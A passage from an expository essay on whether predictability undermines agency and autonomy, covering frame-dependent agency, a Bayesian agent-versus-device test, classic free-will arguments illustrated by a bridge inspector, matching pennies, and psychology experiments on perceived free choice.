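Some definitions accept this dependence. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (David Abel and co-authors, 2025) argues that we can attribute agency to a system only relative to a reference frame, a set of arbitrary prior commitments. One commitment is the system's boundary, since nearly all agents have several plausible ones. Another is the choice of causal variables. Sometimes one plausible choice of variables identifies an agent as the source of an action, while another equally plausible choice identifies no agent at all.

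They take agency to have four key properties and argue that each depends on the frame, so agreeing on where a system ends wouldn't settle whether it is an agent.

A quantity can depend on a frame and still be meaningful. A passenger's speed depends on whether we measure it relative to the train or the ground, but we can convert one value into the other. Similarly, the formulas of Krakauer and colleagues show how the autonomy measure A changes when the observer learns more history or when we move the boundary. These conversions require the joint probabilities of all the variables involved, which we rarely know. They also don't determine which frame to use when we want to know who or what is responsible for an action.

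*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) uses Bayes' rule to calculate an observer's probability that a system is an agent, based only on how the system behaves. The paper turns Dennett's physical and intentional stances into two kinds of hypothesis about that behaviour. A device hypothesis directly specifies which output follows each input, while an agent hypothesis specifies what the system is trying to optimise. The paper illustrates the method with objects moving through a simple grid world.

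In a simplified example, an object moves along a corridor. If it is an agent, it is heading for one of the two ends, with equal probability. If it is a device, every square of the corridor has a fixed instruction to go left or right, also with equal probability. We watch the object move right through five new squares. The probability of this is 1/2 if the object is an agent and (1/2)⁵ = 1/32 if it is a device, so the evidence favours the agent by 16 to 1.

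| Initial probability of an agent | After 5 moves to the right | After 10 moves to the right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 94% | 99.8% |
| 1% | 14% | 84% |

The two observers in the table disagree more after five moves than at the start, but if the object keeps moving right, both eventually become almost certain that it is an agent. Observers who use different reference frames may never agree. The result also depends on which devices the observers consider. An observer who thinks that a simple device may always move right would treat ten moves to the right as weaker evidence of an agent. The observers must also agree beforehand on which object they are watching and what counts as its input, so the method of Orseau and colleagues presupposes a boundary.

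Here a system gains credit when its goal makes its behaviour predictable, whereas A often falls when an observer can predict a system from its surroundings. But an observer can't always identify a goal from behaviour alone. As long as the tide is regular, the tide clock behaves exactly like a machine that monitors the sea with the goal of pointing to the right mark.

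## Whether predictability takes autonomy away: arguments and experiments

Some philosophers think we aren't free if someone else can predict what we will do, and others think this makes no difference. Similarly, the method of Orseau and colleagues and conditional autonomy (A) give different results for predictable systems.

Suppose Clara inspects a railway bridge every morning and closes it if and only if a crack in one of the girders is more than 5 millimetres wide. A train driver who has measured the crack knows before she arrives what she will decide.

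### The case that the agent adds nothing

If the driver can work out Clara's decision from the crack, the crack seems to determine her decision and Clara seems to add nothing. The railway could replace her with a gauge wired to a signal, and the trains would stop on the same days.

Peter van Inwagen's consequence argument, from *An Essay on Free Will* (1983), supports this conclusion. If determinism is true, everything we do follows from the laws of nature and the state of the world before we were born. Neither of these is up to us, so van Inwagen argues that what follows from them isn't up to us either. Likewise, Clara has no control over the width of the crack, or over the upbringing that made her careful. (The argument is about what determines an act, and successful prediction is at most a sign of that. The weather might be fully determined even if nobody can forecast it a year ahead.)

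But to predict Clara's decision, the driver relies on assumptions about her as well as the crack. He assumes that she measures accurately, wants to prevent accidents and applies a limit of 5 millimetres. If a colleague with a limit of 8 millimetres took over, the driver would be wrong whenever the crack was between 5 and 8 millimetres wide. Even the gauge would need someone to choose its limit. These assumptions are easy to overlook because they are the same every morning, like the rules of Simon's ant.

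So the driver's success doesn't show that Clara contributes nothing. It also doesn't show whether she is free if her character and the crack together allow only one decision.

### Mill, Hobart and Wolf

In *A System of Logic* (1843), John Stuart Mill holds that anyone who knew a person's character and all the motives acting on them could predict their conduct as surely as any physical event. He doesn't think this makes us less free. Friends who know us well are often certain how we will act, and we may be offended if they aren't. He thinks predictability seems to threaten freedom because the word "necessity" suggests a force that would prevail however hard we resisted. Applied to human action, he argues, the word should mean only that an act regularly follows from its causes. No irresistible force makes Clara close the bridge. She would leave it open if she wanted to, and she might well feel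 insulted if the driver thought she might ignore a dangerous crack.

Followers of the social reformer Robert Owen held that circumstances form our character. Mill replied that our own wish to change our character is one of those circumstances. That gives us some influence over what we become, although van Inwagen could answer that the wish has causes too.

Mill's reply shows that foreseeing an act isn't the same as forcing it, but when agents' acts follow the facts exactly, it doesn't show how to tell those who judge by the facts from those who merely comply. A guard who carries out every order is also predictable from his character, because obedience is one of his traits, and he too would act differently if he wanted to. Yet the orders direct him in a way that the crack doesn't direct Clara.

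R. E. Hobart, the pen name of the American philosopher Dickinson Miller, goes further in *Free Will as Involving Determination and Inconceivable Without It* (1934). He argues that if an act doesn't follow from the agent's character, the agent didn't really produce it, and a demon might as well have put the decision into their head. Suppose that one morning in ten, by chance, Clara does the opposite of what her rule requires. The driver's uncertainty about her decision is then 0.469 bits. But nothing about Clara explains what happens on those mornings, so the unpredictability doesn't make her more autonomous. It doesn't raise A either, because A excludes this kind of noise. Hobart's argument counts against chance as a source of autonomy, but it doesn't show that every determined act belongs to the agent, since the guard's acts are determined too.

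Susan Wolf's *Asymmetrical Freedom* (1980) applies most directly to agents like Clara. Wolf argues that a person whom good reasons determine to do the right thing deserves full credit for it. We are praising someone when we say they couldn't hurt a fly. But a person whose upbringing has left them unable to see or act on the reasons against doing wrong doesn't deserve blame. Responsibility depends on whether the person is able to do the right thing for the right reasons. Clara can't bring herself to leave the bridge open with a 6-millimetre crack, but she would have left it open if the crack had been 4 millimetres wide. She would gain nothing from being able to ignore the dangerous crack.

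Another inspector might be so afraid of bridges that he closes this one every day. The driver can predict both him and Clara with certainty, so the conditional entropy of the decision is zero for both, and both close the bridge when the crack is wide. But the frightened inspector would have closed it even if it had been sound, so Wolf's view distinguishes him from Clara.

John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza object to Wolf's asymmetry because a wrongdoer can also deserve blame without having had an alternative. Suppose a hidden device would have forced a thief to steal if he had hesitated, but he never hesitated. He couldn't have avoided the theft, yet he seems just as much to blame as any other thief. This objection concerns blame, so it doesn't affect Wolf's claim about people like Clara.

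That claim is harder to apply to bacteria or thermostats, because they don't respond to moral reasons. We could replace "good reasons" with "whatever serves the system's goal", but a thermostat would then pass the test, even though someone else chose its setting. Wolf's argument therefore gives us a reason not to count accurate responses to the facts against a system's autonomy, but it doesn't show that a system with such responses governs itself.

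Zwick (2015), in *Freedom as a Natural Phenomenon*, describes a case in which following the environment closely increases freedom. A horse tied to a moving cart can gain some free motion by running with it instead of being dragged. An observer who knows the cart's route can predict the horse's route either way. Zwick thinks freedom comes in degrees, depending on how far internal factors prevail over external ones. He also thinks it requires a mixture of determinism and randomness (or a deterministic system close to chaos), because pure determinism would rule out the variety of actions that freedom needs. Clara is a difficulty for this last point, because her decisions vary as the crack varies, and she needs no randomness to respond differently on different days.

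### An opponent who makes predictions

The driver's prediction has no effect on the crack, so Clara loses nothing if he knows what she will do. This changes if an opponent benefits from a correct prediction. In the game of matching pennies, two players each put down a coin, heads or tails up. The matcher wins if the coins show the same side, and the evader wins if they differ.

Suppose the evader plays heads with probability p, and the matcher has modelled the evader well enough to know p. The matcher's best reply is to play whichever side the evader is more likely to play, so the evader wins with probability min(p, 1 − p).

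| Probability that the evader plays heads | Evader wins | Entropy of the evader's move, in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 1 |
| 0.6 | 40% | 0.97 |
| 0.8 | 20% | 0.72 |
| 1 | 0% | 0 |

The evader does best by tossing a fair coin, which leaves the matcher with 1 bit of uncertainty. The tosses must also be independent of each other. An evader who simply alternated would play each side half the time, but the matcher would soon notice the pattern and win every round. As Zwick puts it in more general terms, random choice with fixed probabilities is optimal in zero-sum games without a saddle point. (In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss. A saddle point is a pair of moves from which neither player could gain by switching alone.)

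The best probabilities depend on the stakes. If the evader receives three coins for winning with heads but only one for winning with tails, it does best by playing heads a quarter of the time. The average gain is then 0.75 coins whether the matcher plays heads (¾ × 1) or tails (¼ × 3). The entropy of the evader's move drops to 0.81 bits. An observer who knows the rules can therefore calculate exactly how unpredictable a good player will be.

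For the regulator with three settings discussed earlier, all unpredictable variation was error. But in matching pennies, an evader that correctly models a skilled opponent has a reason to be unpredictable. If the opponent is unskilled and always plays heads, the evader's best reply is always tails, so anyone who knows the opponent's habit can predict the evader perfectly. A good model therefore makes a system predictable from its environment only if the environment doesn't exploit predictions of the system's behavior.

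The game doesn't justify using A as a measure of autonomy. A counts only randomness that a system has stored. It is therefore zero if the evader tosses the coin during each round, but 1 bit if the evader tosses a hundred coins in the morning and follows the list all day, even though the opponent notices no difference.

### Forecasts that the agent hears

A prediction can also change an act because the agent learns of it. Donald MacKay, a British physicist who studied the brain, used this to defend free choice in *On the Logical Indeterminacy of a Free Choice* (1960), even assuming that the brain is a deterministic machine.

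Suppose a scientist knows the complete state of Clara's brain and calculates what it will do tomorrow. If Clara hears the forecast and believes it, her brain is no longer in the state the scientist used in the calculation, because her beliefs depend on the state of her brain. The scientist can look instead for a forecast that will come true if she believes it. But that forecast is only sure to be accurate if she believes it, so she wouldn't be mistaken to disbelieve it. MacKay concludes that there is no complete forecast of her brain that Clara would be right to believe and wrong to disbelieve. In this sense her choice is undetermined for her, even though a scientist who doesn't tell her the forecast can predict it.

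MacKay's argument is about complete descriptions of the brain, and it is weaker when applied to predictions of what a person will do. If someone tells Clara that she will close the bridge when the crack reaches 7 millimetres, she will agree, and she will close it when the crack reaches that width. Hearing the prediction changes her brain a little but doesn't change her decision.

Knowing a prediction changes an agent's acts most when the agent wants to prove it wrong, a case Michael Scriven described in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior* (1965). A simple machine can behave the same way. Suppose a display shows a forecast p of whether a lamp will be on (1) or off (0), and a circuit then sets the lamp to a = 1 − p. A correct forecast would need p = 1 − p, which neither 0 nor 1 satisfies, so every forecast shown is false even though the circuit is deterministic. If the circuit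 instead set the lamp to match the display, either forecast would come true.

Scriven's agent has the same data as the predictor, knows the same laws and can calculate as well, so it can work out the forecast without being told and then do something else. If this were possible, even a forecast kept secret from the agent would fail.

*Scriven on Human Unpredictability* (1966), by David Lewis and Jane Richardson, identifies the flaw in Scriven's argument. The predictor and the agent can't both have enough time to finish their calculations. If the agent calculates for n steps before it acts, and the predictor has to simulate all of them, the predictor needs more than n steps. The agent would also need more than n steps to repeat the predictor's calculation, but it has only n. With enough time, either could outdo a given opponent, but it doesn't follow that both could do so at once.

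Stefaan Cuypers and Stefan Rummens draw a more general distinction in *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability* (2010). An observer outside a deterministic universe could in principle predict everything that happens in it. A predictor inside the universe may be unable to, because its forecast is one of the causes of what happens next. The failure of predictions made from inside therefore isn't evidence against determinism.

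Sealed predictions can still succeed. If we know that the display will show "off", we can write "on" on a piece of paper, put it in a drawer and be right every time. Once we know what the display shows, we have no uncertainty about the lamp, so a person who always does the opposite of what she hears is just as predictable from her surroundings as one who always obeys, and both have an A of zero.

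Even a public forecast can be accurate if it gives a quantity and people react gradually. Herbert Simon showed this for elections in 1954. Suppose 60% of voters support a candidate, but every percentage point above 50 in a published forecast lowers her share of the vote by half a point, because some supporters stay at home. If a newspaper forecasts 60%, she gets 55%. If it forecasts 56.7%, she gets 60 − 0.5 × 6.7, which is also 56.7%. An accurate forecast always exists if the result depends continuously on the forecast. Scriven's agent can make every forecast wrong because it jumps from one act to the other.

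### Random behaviour and the impression of free choice

In experiments, randomness makes an act seem more free, though Hobart's argument suggests it shouldn't. In *Mistaking Randomness for Free Will* (2011), Ebert and Wegner asked Harvard students to press P or Q a hundred times, following a prompt on the screen. The prompts strictly alternated for some students and were chosen at random for others. The students then rated how much choice they had had, for example whether they could have pressed a different key.

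In another experiment, people watched small triangles on a screen and imagined that the triangles were aliens. Each triangle went through nine movements, including steps, turns and rests, seven times. One triangle repeated the same sequence, and the other shuffled the order each time. A further version marked in white all the flat ground the alien would visit, and the viewers learned that it couldn't leave this ground.

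| Experiment | People analysed | Perceived choice, fixed sequence | Perceived choice, random sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own key presses | 214 | 3.41 | 3.81 |
| Aliens | 271 | 2.76 | 3.36 |
| Aliens on marked ground | 91 | 2.67 | 3.26 |

The differences are consistent but modest on a scale from 1 to 5. In the experiment with key presses, the students' general beliefs about free will made no detectable difference.

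The key-press result looks strange in terms of information, because students felt freer when the screen supplied more of the information about their next act. Students with random prompts resembled the system that copies a fair coin, which has an inflow of 1 bit, while the others resembled the system that copies an alternating lamp, which has no inflow. The difference was clearest on the questions about whether they could have acted otherwise. On the questions about choosing freely, it was smaller and not statistically reliable within either version of the task.

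It is less clear that viewers were wrong about the aliens on marked ground. Ebert and Wegner argue that the terrain shaped both aliens equally, so the random one was no freer. But the white area showed only where an alien would go, not when it would turn or rest. The nine movements can be ordered in 7,560 ways, so each new shuffle gives the viewer almost 13 bits of surprise, while the repeating alien gives none after its first round. Viewers may have been responding to this real difference in how far the terrain determined the behaviour. However, they didn't hold the random alien on marked ground more responsible for harm than the repeating one (3.03 compared with 3.00).

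According to Ebert and Wegner, a random act looks free only if it also makes sense in its context. They note that this condition holds whenever someone chooses between two similarly attractive options.

Unpredictability can also make an object seem to have a mind. In *Making Sense by Making Sentient*, Waytz, Morewedge and colleagues (2010) asked 49 students how often their computer had problems and how much it seemed to have a mind of its own. The two ratings correlated at 0.52. In a second sample of 63 students, the frequency of problems correlated at 0.34 with the impression that the computer had beliefs and desires.

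Frequent faults might differ from smooth operation in other ways, such as being more annoying, so the team also ran an experiment in which 32 people read descriptions of 30 gadgets. One was a moving alarm clock called Clocky. In the predictable version, the owner can program Clocky either to run away or to jump on top of them when they press snooze. In the unpredictable version, it does one or the other. Participants rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, how much each gadget had a mind, intentions, free will, consciousness and emotions. The average was 2.02 for unpredictable gadgets and 1.69 for predictable ones. Participants also found the unpredictable gadgets less attractive and less efficient, so they weren't simply rating them higher on everything.

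Both averages are close to the bottom of the scale, and the descriptions differ in control as well as predictability. The owner controls the predictable Clocky but not the unpredictable one. People may therefore have attributed slightly more mind to gadgets that nobody else controlled, which would be a sensible response to a lack of heteronomy. In an earlier study that Waytz and colleagues cite, people likewise described moving marbles as more like intentional agents when they could not control the marbles.

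Waytz and colleagues think we attribute minds to things partly to understand and predict them. They found that people attributed more humanlike qualities to an object when they had an incentive to predict it correctly. In their final study, thinking of an object in humanlike terms made it seem more predictable. So unpredictability may prompt us to take what Dennett calls the intentional stance, but we take it to make the behaviour predictable.

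### Perfect prediction and manipulation

In *It's OK if 'my brain made me do it'*, Nahmias, Shepard and Reuter (2014) tested whether people think prediction undermines free will. Participants read about future brain scanners that perfectly predict every decision from earlier brain activity. Most still said the person in the story had free will and was responsible, unless the technology also allowed someone to manipulate the decision. Results were similar when the story emphasised that the mind is physical, and when mind readers replaced the scanners.

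This seems to support Mill, since people distinguish between foreseeing a decision and interfering with it. But Rose, Buckwalter and Nichols (2015), in *Neuroscientific Prediction and the Intrusion of Intuitive Metaphysics*, suspected that participants hadn't accepted the story. They gave the same texts to new participants and analysed 102 answers. In one version, neuroscientists correctly predict that Jill will vote for Green as governor, and 94% said that she had voted freely. In the other, the neuroscientists manipulate her into voting for Black, and nobody said that she had voted freely.

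Rose and his co-authors then looked at how the people who gave these typical answers understood the rest of the story.

| Question about Jill | "Yes" among those who called the predicted vote free | "Yes" among those who called the manipulated vote unfree |
|---|---|---|
| Could she have voted for someone else after the brain activity had occurred? | 69% | 12% |
| Could she have done so when she became aware of how she would vote? | 81% | 26% |
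| Could she have changed her mind at that point? | 84% | 21% |

In the story, the brain activity predicts Jill's vote with certainty, so Rose and colleagues conclude that most of these people misread the story by assuming that her choice was still open. A second experiment with 89 participants gave a similar pattern, and a statistical analysis suggested that the belief in her free will led to the misreading. That analysis is weak evidence about causes, because participants gave both answers in the same survey and the researchers did not separately vary their belief in her freedom.

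"Could have" is also ambiguous. Someone who says that Clara could have left the bridge open may mean only that she would have done so if the crack had been smaller. When *Folk Intuitions and the Conditional Ability to Do Otherwise* drew participants' attention to the difference between this conditional ability and the ability to act otherwise in exactly the same circumstances, their answers largely supported the view that determinism rules out free will. Even so, 31% of those who called Jill's predicted vote free said that she couldn't have voted differently once the brain activity had occurred, so at least some people seem to accept that a vote can be both settled and free.

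Predictions like those in the story are still far from reality. Nahmias (2015) notes in *Scientific American* that actual predictions from brain activity were only 10 percent better than a coin flip. If that means 60% correct for a choice between two equally likely options, the scan removes only 0.03 of the 1 bit of uncertainty.

### Predicting oneself and other people

Pronin and Kugler (2010), in *People believe they have more free will than others*, found that participants rated their own past and future as less predictable in advance than those of their peers, even though people usually know more about their own circumstances and plans than about other people's. Participants also saw more possible paths, whether good or bad, in their own future. They expected intentions and desires, rather than personality, history or chance features of the situation, to guide their own future behaviour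 more than their peers'. Inside Science's *Everyone Thinks Everyone Else Has Less Free Will* (2010) put the difference in predictability at about one point on a seven-point scale.

Chandrashekar, Permut and colleagues (2024) repeated the experiment on predictability three times in *Do People Believe They Are Less Predictable Than Others?* Participants rated events such as their choice of university, a dating failure and their future career, either for themselves or for someone close to them. The effect size d is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the ratings.

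| Sample | Own life | Other person's life | Effect size d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original study | – | – | 1.08 |
| 47 students in Hong Kong | 3.63 | 4.34 | 0.84 |
| 126 US students | 4.25 | 4.57 | 0.30 |
| 424 online participants, rating one person each | 3.27 | 3.58 | 0.33 |
| 434 online participants, rating both | 3.44 | 3.44 | 0.00 |

The effect is therefore probably real but much smaller than the original study suggested, and the result for the 126 US students is too uncertain to count as support on its own. None of the replications showed a reliable difference for past events alone. When the same people rated both themselves and someone else, the difference disappeared. This suggests that the difference doesn't come from a firm belief that one is freer than others, since people seem to correct it once they can compare the two ratings.

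Chandrashekar and colleagues also question what the ratings measure. Someone may call their own future unpredictable because they feel free, or because they think people in general are bad at forecasting. The standard questionnaires on belief in free will don't directly mention unpredictability.

For beliefs, the difference between self and others is reversed. PsyPost's *People judge others to be more able to change their beliefs* (2020) reports on research by Corey Cusimano and Geoffrey Goodwin, whose participants thought that other people could change their beliefs more easily than the participants could change their own. They thought so even when the other person held the same belief, or was a best friend or partner. They were more likely to cite evidence or arguments for a belief when judging their own control over it than when judging someone else's.

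So people feel that the evidence leaves them little choice about what to believe. An accurate model ought to work this way, because an inspector who could freely choose to believe that the crack was only 2 millimetres wide would be a poor one. Their experience also suggests that when people are aware of their reasons, they don't always take a lack of alternatives as a sign of outside control.

### Behaviour that fits the circumstances

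Unpredictability makes things look free, but they look as if they have goals when their behaviour fits their circumstances. Even infants seem to react to this fit. In *Taking the Intentional Stance at 12 Months of Age* (1995), György Gergely, Gergely Csibra and two colleagues repeatedly showed one-year-olds an animation of a small circle jumping over a barrier to reach a larger circle. Then they removed the barrier. In one test the small circle still made the familiar jump, and in the other it took the direct path, which the infants had never seen.

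Infants tend to look longer at events they don't expect. These infants looked longer at the familiar but now pointless jump than at the new, direct path. A control group that had seen the same jump with the barrier out of the way, where jumping served no purpose, showed no such difference. The first group had apparently learned that the small circle was trying to reach the large one, and not just how it moved.

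Gergely and Csibra later proposed that infants relate an action, a goal and the constraints of the situation by expecting the agent to take the most efficient action available, so they can infer any one of the three from the other two. This is the same relation, a = best(e, g), that allowed an observer to predict Dennett's mouse. In a related experiment, one-year-olds who saw a circle jump, but not what was beneath it, seemed to infer that there was an obstacle. Shari Liu and Elizabeth Spelke (2017) found that infants as young as six months expect agents to jump no higher than they need to clear a barrier.

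When circumstances allow only one good act, the better a system's behaviour fits the situation, the more clearly it seems to have a goal, but the more predictable it is to an observer who knows the situation. Anyone who judges freedom by unpredictability will then consider it less free. Part of this conflict between fit and unpredictability is only apparent, because the experiments measured different attributions. Ebert and Wegner's random aliens got higher ratings for free choice, but not reliably higher ones for being intentional or purposeful.

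The two cues can also occur together or both be absent.

| Behaviour | Unpredictable from the circumstances | Fits the circumstances and a goal |
|---|---|---|
| Clara closes the bridge because of a wide crack | no | yes |
| Evader tosses a coin against a skilled matcher | yes | yes |
| Clara breaks her rule by chance | yes | no |
| Frightened inspector closes a sound bridge | no | no |

To test which cue matters more, an experiment would need to vary both and ask the same questions about all four combinations. Ebert and Wegner deliberately gave their aliens no visible goal, and the infants in the 1995 experiment saw the same jump repeatedly. Viewers in these experiments therefore never had to choose between an agent that predictably does the sensible thing and one that surprises them for no reason.
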